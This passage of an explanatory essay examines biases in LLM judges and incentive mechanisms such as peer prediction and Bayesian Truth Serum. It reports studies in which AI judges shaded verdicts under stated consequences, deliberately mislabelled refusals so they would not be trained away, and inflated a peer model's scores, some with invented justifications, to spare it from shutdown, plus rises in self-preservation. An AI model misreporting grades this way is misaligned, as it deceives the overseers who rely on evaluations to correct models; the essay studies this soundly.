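
All three contestants are equally accurate and the judge has no preference for any of them, but it gives them very different scores. It marks the first contestant's mistakes as correct because it makes the same mistakes itself.

Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in real judges. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 subjects, both as multiple choice and in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on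 multiple choice (51% against 41%).

The average correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the contestants was 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained statistically significant for all nine. This adjusted correlation was generally lower for larger judges, at 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which is an open problem.

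Shared mistakes also complicate the test that compares a judge's own wrong answers with another model's. If the two models make the same mistakes, the judge will favour both models' wrong answers, and the test will subtract this favouritism along with the effect of hard questions.

Choosing judges that make different mistakes may be getting harder. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On MMLU-Pro and a second benchmark, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. All the models came from a public leaderboard in use by early 2025, so the trend may not hold for newer ones.

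Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a large panel. If eleven judges make independent errors of equal size, averaging their grades cuts the variance of the error to 1/11, or about 9%, of one judge's. If each pair of judges has errors with a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to 0.3 + 0.7/11, or about 36%, which is higher than the 33% that three independent judges would achieve. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 30%.

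### What a judge sees besides the answer

A judge's grade for an answer can also depend on what others have said about the question. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each model then answered again, both with and without first reading the opinions of six invented people. On TruthfulQA, the average probability that an answer endorsed a chosen wrong claim was 14.2% without the opinions. It rose to 32.6% when all six people supported the claim, but fell only to 9.0% when all six gave the correct answer.

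The researchers had judges rate each revised answer from 1 to 5, once with the six opinions and once without, to separate changes in the answers from changes in the judging. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic difference in the ratings came from the opinions' effect on the judge. The same four models judged answers on all three benchmarks, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini joined them on TruthfulQA.

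On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B tended to raise its ratings when all six people were right and lower them when all six were wrong. Six correct opinions multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by about 1.9 (estimated effect 0.637). Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and both GPT models did the reverse, while Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. The estimates do not show whether judges were following the majority, because the analysis did not record whether the answer under review agreed with the majority.

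Even without seeing the opinions, the four open judges agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They also had trouble telling correct answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the benchmarks' correct answers 3.91 and known wrong answers 2.32, compared with 4.90 and 1.60 when they had the answer key.

The people and their opinions were invented, and most of the judges were small, so stronger judges in real discussions may behave differently. But in the tournament of twelve models, judges saw all the answers to a question together, so the other eleven could affect each answer's grade. Averaging might cancel some of these reactions if judges react in opposite directions, but the result would then depend on which judges were on the panel.

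### An AI judge of AI-written reviews

According to Times Higher Education, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard took 134 human reviews of 124 academic papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays scholars to review drafts, and had Claude Opus write an equivalent review for each. GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases.

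The writer and the judge came from different companies, so this was not self-preference in the strict sense. GPT-5.5 may still have favoured machine-written prose, as the judges of résumés seem to have done, but the 13-point gap does not measure such a bias, because an unbiased judge would have produced the same gap if the AI reviews were better in every pair and the editors misjudged about one pair in eight.

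The editors' figure is also imprecise. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% is 26 of 30 verdicts. Even if those verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%. Still, the editors mostly agreed with GPT-5.5, so a bias peculiar to AI judges is unlikely to explain the whole result.

People can be swayed by polished writing too. In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave, drawing partly on a critique by Claude Opus 5.5, objects that the judges did not have the papers under review, so they could see whether a review was thorough and well organised but could do little to check whether its criticisms were right. Musgrave adds that the study had no placebo test to separate style from substance. A model could, for example, rewrite each human review in its own style without changing its points. If the preference for AI reviews then shrank, style would account for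 part of it.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI conference, and a survey of authors, reviewers and senior committee members. Across 5,834 responses, respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, so the people who answered may not be typical.

### Which biases can a reward change?

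Many of the biases described here probably distort the judge's signal. The judge is already reporting that signal honestly, so a reward for honesty gives it no reason to change its verdict.

Training can also improve the signal if someone later checks the answers. Under the quadratic rule, a judge that is 90% confident in its own wrong answers scores 0.19 on each, but it would have scored 0.75 had it stated 50% confidence. Training on this reward lowers the judge's confidence in the answers it tends to overrate. When the reward depends instead on the report of another judge that makes the same mistake, training can reinforce the error, which is why correlated errors are a problem for peer prediction.

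A simple instruction can reduce some biases, though more in some models than in others. Telling judges to ignore authorship cut Llama 3.3-70B's preference for its own résumé summaries by 49 points, but DeepSeek-V3's by only 12. Developers can address the remaining bias by changing the evaluation, for instance by choosing judges that make different mistakes and testing each one on answers of known quality.

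## Do LLM judges shade their verdicts when something is at stake?

Changing the stakes while keeping the answer the same can expose strategic grading. A convincing test also has to reverse the consequence, because judges may react to any mention of stakes, just as they react to names, positions and invented opinions. For example, a judge might be lenient when told that a low grade would shut a model down. If it becomes strict when told that a high grade would do so, the consequence is influencing its grades. If it is lenient both times, the extra sentence in the prompt may just have changed how it approaches the task.

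### One added sentence

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open models label the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four different prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequence. The other three each added one: developers would retrain low-scoring models, permanently withdraw low-scoring models, or release high-scoring models to millions of users.

The judges' verdicts changed most on borderline answers, whose harmful or misleading content was easy to excuse. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each judge marked unsafe, for two sets of 150 drawn from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard.

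| Judge and benchmark | No consequence | Retraining | Withdrawal | Wide release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

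On HarmBench, every judge was more lenient when the prompt mentioned any of the three consequences. The largest drop in the share of answers marked unsafe, from 33.1% to 23.3%, amounts to about 15 answers. On WildGuard, the judges were not consistently more lenient. Across both benchmarks and all kinds of answers, the judges marked 2 to 4 percentage points fewer answers unsafe when the prompt mentioned a consequence.

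Gupta and colleagues report leniency in 58 of 72 comparisons, but this count includes ties. In their tables, the judges were more lenient in 46 comparisons, unchanged in 10 and stricter in 16. The results still lean toward leniency, but the comparisons are not independent because each baseline is used in three of them. If a judge was unusually strict in its baseline run, all three comparisons would look lenient. Each judge also graded each answer only once per prompt, so the experiment cannot show how much verdicts vary from run to run.

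The researchers expected judges to become stricter when a high score meant release to millions of users, and they call the leniency they found a paradox. It's less puzzling if the judge favours the model it is grading. The graded model benefits from a high score in all three prompts, so a judge that wanted to protect it would be lenient every time, but so would a judge that simply grades more leniently when told that the evaluation matters. A fourth prompt, in which a high score led to the model's withdrawal, could have separated these explanations.

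Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and report none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal this kind of bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so the count of zero could be due to a fault in the search. The paper's full tables also account for only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments.

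### Labels that would train a behaviour away

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, did reverse the consequence. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction from its operator, the party that had deployed it. The instructions concerned either experiments meant to distress AI models or a system for watching citizens. The judges had to label the model as compliant or non-compliant with these instructions, and "non-compliant" was correct every time because the model had refused.

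In the standard prompt, the researchers told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage the same behaviour in future models. In the reversed prompt, they said this about transcripts labelled compliant. A third prompt left out the sentence about consequences. Each judge made 90 calls per prompt.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls under the standard prompt, 16.7% under the reversed prompt and 27.8% when the prompt left out the consequence. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% under the standard prompt to 3.3% under the reversed one. The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so these swings of about 70 points are strong evidence that the consequence changed the verdict. The written reasoning supports this, since several judges acknowledged the refusal but chose the wrong label because the right one would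 train away behaviour they approved of.

Some of the wrong labels came from a loose definition of compliance. Judges argued, for example, that a model refusing its operator was still complying with its developer's rules. Lynch and colleagues therefore added to the definition that any refusal, even an ethical one, counted as non-compliance. Under the standard prompt, this change cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model now returned no usable label in 75.6% of calls, usually because it declined to give one. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

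Another test kept the original definition but added an option to decline. The Claude judges mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave a wrong label in 26.7% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. These errors nearly vanished when the consequence was reversed. A forced choice between two labels does not explain the errors, since the judges could have declined.

The pattern also appeared when a model conducted a whole audit before labelling the result. Under the standard consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, none of the models gave the wrong label.

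Judges from other companies gave wrong labels far less often in the main experiment, at rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to defend and did not search as hard for cases that would lead the other models to give wrong labels.

### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

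The Claude judges were protecting a behaviour, whereas *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes experiments in which the judge could protect a particular model. The researchers, from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, tested two Claude models (Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), two Gemini models (3 Pro and 3 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

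A supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the two grading tasks. In one, the judge reads a year of another AI agent's revenue and costs and grades it from A to C. Under the company's rules, a product that loses money gets a C, which leads to shutdown. The agent lost money, so C is the only honest grade. In the other task, the judge scores 20 of the peer's answers, and the company will shut the peer down if its average falls below a threshold, usually 80%.

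When the outcome depends on a threshold, a small lie can change it. Suppose the peer answered 14 of the 20 questions correctly. If the judge reports the true score of 70%, the company shuts the peer down, but the judge can save it by marking two wrong answers as right and reporting 80%.

The researchers also varied the judge's history with the peer, without asking the judge to protect the peer. Before grading, the judge retrieved a record of games in which the two had to trust each other, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

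Potter and colleagues report that all eight models protected peers in some way, even peers with a poor record, and protected trusted peers more. The highest reported rate, 99%, covers several kinds of misbehaviour, not only score inflation. The rates for score inflation are differences from a baseline, so ordinary grading errors do not count as protection.

Comparing how judges grade trusted and distrusted peers cannot by itself establish a strategic motive, because a judge told that a colleague is highly trustworthy might rate its work more generously even if nothing depended on the grade. The models' reasoning is better evidence of motive. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro reportedly made up technical reasons for marking wrong answers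 as correct, noting that this would lift the peer above the threshold, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often objected openly and refused the task. A refusal is much less harmful than a false score to anyone relying on the grades, because it is visible.

#### Does the result hold up?

Researchers in the Second Look Fellowship repeated the experiments on five of the models (*Peer preservation in LLMs*, 2026) and mostly found effects in the same direction. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, they also got different rates from the ones they had published, possibly because Google had changed the model behind its public interface. The evidence that models protect peers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular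 rate.

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the rates of protecting the human and the AI did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that models are loyal specifically to other AIs, and suggests a more general reluctance to give a grade that hurts someone. But the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference. The researchers report 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 in another, and even with 100, the margin of error on the difference between two rates near 50% is about 14 points.

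In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 shutdown decisions in three situations: evaluating themselves with no mention of a peer, evaluating themselves with a peer mentioned, and evaluating a peer. Mentioning a peer during self-evaluation raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. Yang also found that peer-preservation was a distinct behaviour. The models fell into three groups: those that overrode the decision, those that refused on principle and those that complied fully.

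A change of 81 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it came from adding background information. If such a small addition can trigger the behaviour, a real evaluation with different wording might produce much less of it, or more.

#### Role-play and scenario cues

Sceptics suspect that such experiments read like stories in which the model is supposed to rescue its friend. Kahn cites Google DeepMind research on earlier reports of models scheming to avoid their own shutdown, which found that the behaviour came largely from prompts stressing the importance of achieving the model's goal and nearly disappeared without them. The researchers added that companies almost never use such language.

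Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. That answers the specific objection, but the setup contains other cues. The judge works for a fictional company called OpenBrain, reads a numerical trust score for its peer, and learns that it cannot ask anyone for clarification. In follow-up conditions aimed at several of these cues, the researchers replace OpenBrain with real company names, replace the trust games with ordinary chat, pair models from different developers, drop the part of the prompt that encourages independent action, and add explicit instructions to comply.

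Potter and colleagues themselves list role-play and patterns in the training data among the possible causes, alongside an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve peers. Song replies that the practical risk is the same whatever the cause. She is right about a deployed judge, since a false grade misleads its reader even if the judge was role-playing. But the cause matters a great deal for predicting when judges will shade their grades, because a judge acting out a story will behave differently in a routine evaluation that doesn't resemble a story.

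### Judges that compete with those they grade

None of these experiments had the judge compete against a rival. The judges shaded their grades to protect someone or something, usually by grading too generously. Raising every grade equally can let work pass that should fail, but it doesn't change the ranking. In a peer tournament, the greater worry is that contestants will mark their rivals down.

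An experimenter could test for shading by having a model grade a fixed set of rivals' answers under three prompts. The first would attach no consequence to the grades, the second would say that the developer will keep the top-ranked model, and the third would say that the developer will keep the bottom-ranked model. A judge competing to be kept would lower its rivals' grades under the second prompt and raise them under the third. If the difference between a judge's grades for the same answer under two prompts has a standard deviation of 1 point, the experimenter would need about 200 answers for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 points.

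Measurements of competitive motives can easily go wrong even in games, where such motives seem easier to study because each game has rules, payoffs and often a calculable best strategy. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) audited their own benchmark of 1,855 games among seven models and had to correct several of its first results.

Some errors came from the software. The benchmark limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some models used up the limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the program silently replaced with a fixed move and counted as the model's choice. In one word-matching game, these fixed moves made up 35.7% of all recorded moves, and the published profile of the model Kimi K2 turned out to be invalid.

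The benchmark also measured the models against the wrong ideal strategy. In its bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but the opponent can challenge it. A challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for challenging an honest claim, so challenging breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated for the audit an equilibrium in which players always bluff with a 1 or 2 and tell the truth with a 3 or more, so they bluff on two of the three numbers from 1 to 3.

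The first version derived its target bluffing rate, 0.340, from payoffs that differed from those in the game the models played. A model that bluffed on a third of its low numbers therefore looked nearly perfect, but the corrected equilibrium rate is twice that. The models' bluffing rates ranged from 0.109 to 0.732. A simple estimate of each model's own habits predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium theories.

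Fixing another bug reversed a result about prompt wording. Reframing the prompt left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 0.59 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.08 to about 0.66. A score from such a game therefore depends on how the game is described as well as on the model's strategic ability.

Experiments with judges can go wrong in similar ways. Lynch and colleagues first measured a mislabelling rate of 50.0% for Opus 4.8, but the limit on its reasoning had cut off many calls before it gave a verdict. With a higher limit, they measured 74.4%.

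### No voting rule removes every reason to lie

A designer who cannot rule out strategic judges can try to choose a rule under which lying gains them nothing, but voting rules cannot offer this in general. In the earlier example, three judges rank the answers A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. The Kemeny–Young rule, which picks the order with the fewest disagreements with the judges' rankings, puts A first. A is the last choice of the two judges who prefer B, C, A. If they both report C, B, A instead, the rule puts C first, which they prefer to A.

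| Report by the two judges | A against B | B against C | A against C | Final order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, C, A (honest) | 5 to 2 | 5 to 2 | 3 to 4 | A, B, C |
| C, B, A (false) | 5 to 2 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | C, A, B |

C now beats both of the others and wins. The two judges still don't get B, their favourite, but they prefer C to A, so the lie pays. (Both have to lie. If only one does, the orders A, B, C and C, A, B tie with 9 disagreements each.)

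Replacing Kemeny–Young with another rule would not solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that uses no chance, picks a single winner, allows voters to hold any ranking, and lets each of at least three candidates win for some set of votes. Every such rule either has a dictator, meaning a voter whose favourite always wins, or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. Gibbard's version also covers other kinds of ballots, so asking for scores from 1 to 10 would not avoid the problem.

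The theorem shows only that a judge could gain by lying in some situation. To find such a lie, the judge may need to know roughly how the others will vote. The theorem also doesn't apply unless all its conditions are met, so a designer can sometimes avoid the problem. With only two candidates, for example, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. A designer could also pick one judge at random and let it decide. No judge could then gain by lying, but the verdict would ignore everyone else's opinion.

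### Splitting the judges into halves

Impartial mechanisms avoid the theorem by assuming that each participant cares only about whether it is selected. They then ensure that a participant's votes cannot affect its own chances of selection.

In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2011) studied how a group can select its most popular members when each member votes for any others it supports. A rule is impartial if a member's vote cannot affect whether that member is selected. They proved that no impartial rule without randomness can guarantee that the selected members have any fixed share of the votes received by the most popular members. For example, suppose two members vote for each other and the rule picks the first. If the second withdraws its vote, it still cannot win under an impartial rule, so the rule must pick the first, which now has no votes, over the second, which has one.

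One solution is to split the participants into two halves at random and have each half grade only the other. To choose four of twelve models, for example, the organiser puts six in each half and selects the two highest-graded models from each half. The grades a model gives help decide who wins in the other half but don't affect who wins in its own, so it gains nothing by marking a rival down.

The organiser must fix the number of winners from each half in advance. If the four models with the highest scores overall won instead, a model could improve its chances by giving low grades to everyone in the other half. For the same reason, the organiser cannot merge the two halves' scores into a single leaderboard, so the method is better for choosing a shortlist than for ranking every model.

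Impartiality reduces accuracy even if every judge is perfect, because the method selects two models from each half. The four best of twelve models divide evenly between the halves in only 45% of splits. In another 48%, three of them land in one half and the method misses one. In the remaining 6%, all four land in the same half and it misses two.

The loss is greatest when there is only one winner. The organiser then chooses the winner from one half, picked at random, and counts only the other half's votes. The most popular participant has a 1/2 chance of being in the right half and, if it is, keeps half its votes on average. The winner's expected vote count is therefore at least a quarter of the top count. Alon and colleagues prove that a randomised mechanism can guarantee at least a quarter however many participants it selects, and that the guarantee approaches the full count as the number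 selected grows.

Each model also receives six grades instead of eleven. If judges made independent errors, the variance of the average error would rise from 9% to 17% of a single judge's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would rise only from 36% to 42%, because averaging over more judges doesn't remove the errors they share. The split also removes one distortion, since all six models in a half face the same six judges and a harsh judge lowers all their averages equally.

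### Judges that care about someone else's fate

An impartial mechanism does not address a judge's stake in another participant's success. Two models from the same developer could favour each other if they are in opposite halves. The organiser can prevent this by placing all of a developer's models in the same half, where they cannot affect one another's selection.

In the peer-preservation experiments, models inflated grades even though the arrangement was already impartial, in that the judge wasn't a candidate and its grade could not affect its own selection. The Claude judges that mislabelled refusals also had no selection of their own at stake. They were influenced by what would happen to a behaviour they valued.

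Rewarding accuracy can reduce this kind of shading but not eliminate it, because the quadratic scoring rule penalizes small lies very little. If shading by d lowers a judge's accuracy reward by d² but gains the judge 0.1 × d through the effect on someone else, the judge does best to shade by 0.05. Multiplying the accuracy reward by 10 lowers this to 0.005, but no multiple brings it to zero.

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove a general version of this. If a decision responds to the judges' beliefs at all and the judges have a stake in it, no finite budget can guarantee a decision free of manipulation. In their example, the decision is proportional to the average report. The smallest distortion a mechanism can guarantee is then (γ/β) × (ℓ²/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where γ is the judges' total outside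 stake, β is the budget for rewards, ℓ is how strongly the decision responds to the average report, and n is the number of judges.

By this formula, doubling the number of judges halves the distortion as long as the total stake stays the same. It would stay the same if only a few judges had an interest in the outcome and the added ones were neutral. In a tournament where every judge is also a contestant, each new judge may have its own stake. If so, the total stake γ grows in proportion to n, and adding judges doesn't reduce the distortion. The designer then has to increase the rewards or make the decision less sensitive to the reports.

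Wüthrich and colleagues also assume that someone later observes the outcome and can reward the judges for accuracy. They knew of no peer-prediction mechanism that handles outside stakes when there is no outcome to check.

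## How can honesty be rewarded when nobody knows the right answer?

If nobody will ever check an answer, the designer can compare a judge's report only with other judges' reports. The simplest way is output agreement, which gives two judges a point each if they say the same thing. It can work well in practice. Waggoner and Chen's *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* cites the success of the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture and earn points for typing the same word. A player who sees a dog expects the partner to type "dog", so an accurate description is also the best guess at what the partner will say.

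Rewarding judges for agreeing fails when one of them sees something unusual. Suppose 10% of a set of answers are flawed. A judge notices the flaw in a flawed answer 80% of the time, and mistakenly sees one in a good answer 10% of the time. Two judges read each answer separately, make mistakes independently, and report either "flawed" or "good".

Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The first judge sees a flaw in 80 of the flawed answers and 90 of the sound ones, for a total of 170. The second judge sees a flaw in 64 of those 80 and 9 of those 90, or 73 of the 170 (43%). A judge who has seen a flaw therefore expects to earn 0.43 points by reporting it and 0.57 by saying "good". A judge who has seen no flaw also does better by saying "good", so both judges will call every answer "good".

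Honesty isn't an equilibrium here, even though the judges are fairly accurate, because flaws are rare. It was one in the earlier example of rewarding agreement, where the two verdicts were equally common. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser describe the same problem on the auction site eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement discourages the buyer from complaining.

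### Turning a report into a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published in *Management Science* in 2005) proposed the original peer-prediction method. The designer uses each judge's report to forecast a peer's report, then pays the judge according to how good the forecast was, rather than for matching the peer.

In the example, the designer knows how common flaws are and how often judges make mistakes. If the judge says "flawed", the designer forecasts a 43% chance that the peer will say the same. If the judge says "good", the forecast is 12%, because the peer sees a flaw in 97 of the 830 answers in which the judge sees none. The designer then scores the forecast with the quadratic rule, counting the outcome as 1 if the peer says "flawed" and 0 if it says "good".

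| Judge's report | Forecast that the peer says "flawed" | Points if the peer says "flawed" | Points if the peer says "good" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Flawed" | 43% | 0.674 | 0.816 |
| "Good" | 12% | 0.220 | 0.986 |

If a judge has seen a flaw, there is a 43% chance that the peer will report one. Honesty earns the judge an average of 0.43 × 0.674 + 0.57 × 0.816, or about 0.755 points, while saying "good" earns about 0.657. The peer will still probably say "good", but a judge that lies loses so much when the peer reports a flaw that lying earns less on average. A judge that has seen no flaw averages 0.897 for honesty and 0.799 for falsely reporting a flaw.

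The same argument works for any strictly proper scoring rule. If the peer is honest, the judge can treat the peer's report as an event to forecast. The judge's expected score is highest when the designer's forecast of that report matches the judge's own belief, and only an honest report from the judge produces that forecast. Mutual honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, meaning that a judge that deviates alone lowers its expected score. The judge doesn't have to do the calculations, but it has to rely on the designer to do them correctly.

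The method also requires that different signals lead to different forecasts, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. It fails if a judge is just as likely to report a flaw in a sound answer as in a flawed one. Both reports would then give the same forecast and earn the same reward. (Their own worked example has a misprint. The probability that a second rater likes a product after the first did appears as 0.51, but it should be 0.71, the value they use in the next calculation.)

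#### Effort and outside interests

A judge could also skip the reading and always say "good". If its peer is honest, this earns 0.856 points on average, only 0.017 less than the 0.873 it would earn by reading carefully and reporting honestly. If the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.05 points, the designer can make it worthwhile by multiplying all payments by slightly more than three.

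Miller and colleagues suggest using the same multiplier against outside interests. In the example, honesty earns a judge about 0.098 points more than lying, whatever the judge has seen. If it could gain the equivalent of 0.5 points elsewhere by lying, multiplying the rewards by six would keep it honest. This works because the judge has only two possible reports, whereas a judge reporting probabilities could always gain by shading them slightly. The calculation assumes that the peer is honest, though, and two judges who both want a model to fail can settle on reporting "flawed".

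#### Where the forecasts come from

The two forecasts depend only on how often one judge reports a flaw when another does, so the designer could estimate them from past verdicts without knowing which answers were flawed. Those verdicts must have been honest, and the past answers must resemble the new ones. If judges differ in severity, Miller and colleagues propose estimating separate probabilities for each type of judge.

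If the judge knows something that the designer doesn't, honesty may no longer be its best strategy. Under the quadratic rule, the judge's expected score is higher for whichever forecast is closer to its own belief, and the midpoint between 12% and 43% is about 27%. If the judge knows that the new questions are easy and that only 2% of the answers are flawed, then after seeing a flaw it would expect its peer to report one 20% of the time. That is below the midpoint, so the judge would do better to say "good".

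Miller and colleagues propose letting judges report their beliefs about the whole set of answers, preferably before they read the one under review. A judge may have private information about its peer, such as that the peer tends to mark down long answers. It can then predict the peer's report better than the designer can, and may report that prediction instead of its own assessment. The designer can address this by asking about length separately, so that the forecast of the peer's report already accounts for it.

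### When everyone says "good"

Even if the designer gets every probability right, the judges can earn more by ignoring the answers. If both always say "good", each earns 0.986 points every time, compared with an average of 0.873 when both are honest. Neither would gain by switching, since a judge who says "flawed" while the other says "good" earns only 0.816. Always saying "good" is therefore an uninformative equilibrium. Always saying "flawed" is another, but each judge earns only 0.674.

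The same problem arises with other numbers. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) observe that honesty is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium of the original method. The payments reward a forecast that comes true, and identical reports are very easy to forecast.

Miller and colleagues knew that judges might collude and offered several defences. The designer can choose each judge's peer at random after the reports are in, look for suspicious patterns, or hire an expert to check some answers. With at least three judges, the designer can also balance the budget by subtracting one judge's reward from another's. The rewards then always total zero, so the judges as a group neither gain nor lose by all saying "good", but a judge who breaks the pattern alone still does worse.

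Kong and colleagues show that when there are two possible signals, a designer who knows the prior can usually make honesty earn a higher reward than every other equilibrium by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly modifying the method. A simple fine illustrates how this is possible. Suppose eleven judges read each answer, and each loses 0.3 points whenever the other ten all say "good". A judge's report can't affect its own fine, so the fine doesn't change which report is best.

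If all eleven judges are honest, the other ten unanimously say "good" about 31% of the time, and the fine lowers a judge's average reward from 0.873 to 0.779. If everybody always says "good", the fine applies every time and lowers the reward from 0.986 to 0.686. Both patterns are still equilibria, but honesty now gives the higher average reward.

### Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for designers who don't know the prior. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The participants still need a common prior, but their predictions replace the designer's knowledge of it.

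A judge who reports k receives:

score = log₂(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ log₂(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of judges who report j, and pⱼ is the share that this judge predicted. The average prediction for the judge's own report is yₖ, calculated as a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. The designer chooses α, a positive weight for the second term. (The choice of logarithm changes only the units. Base 2 gives the score in bits.)

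The first term rewards reports that are more common than the judges predicted. The second is a proper scoring rule for the predictions. It is zero if the judge predicts each report's share exactly and negative otherwise.

Suppose a very large number of honest judges read one of the answers from the example. Those who see a flaw predict that 43% of the judges will report one, and those who don't see one predict 12%. The table gives the first part of the score.

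| Answer | Report | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed | "Flawed" | 80% | 33% | +1.27 |
| Flawed | "Good" | 20% | 62% | −1.64 |
| Sound | "Flawed" | 10% | 13% | −0.41 |
| Sound | "Good" | 90% | 85% | +0.09 |

Honest reports score higher on average, even though a judge has no way to determine which half of the table applies. If a judge has seen a flaw, the probability that the answer is really flawed is 47%, so the expected score is +0.38 bits for reporting "flawed" and −0.72 for "good". If it has seen no flaw, the expected score is +0.05 for "good" and −0.37 for "flawed".

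This works because a judge's own impression is evidence that the others don't have. A judge that has seen a flaw expects 43% of judges to report one. It also expects that many of the others have seen no flaw and will predict only 12%, so the average prediction should be below 43%. It therefore expects "flawed" to be more common than the group predicts, though probably still the minority report.

The second term gives judges their only reason to predict carefully, and the first term depends on those predictions. If the answer is flawed, a judge who predicted 43% gets −0.42α bits, while one who predicted 12% gets −1.79α bits.

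Unanimity no longer earns a reward, because if everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and every score is zero. Honest judges average 0.105 × (1 − α) bits in this example, which is above zero if α is less than 1. Prelec proved that, in general, no other equilibrium gives a higher expected information score (the first term of the formula) than honesty, though another equilibrium can match it.

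#### What the method demands

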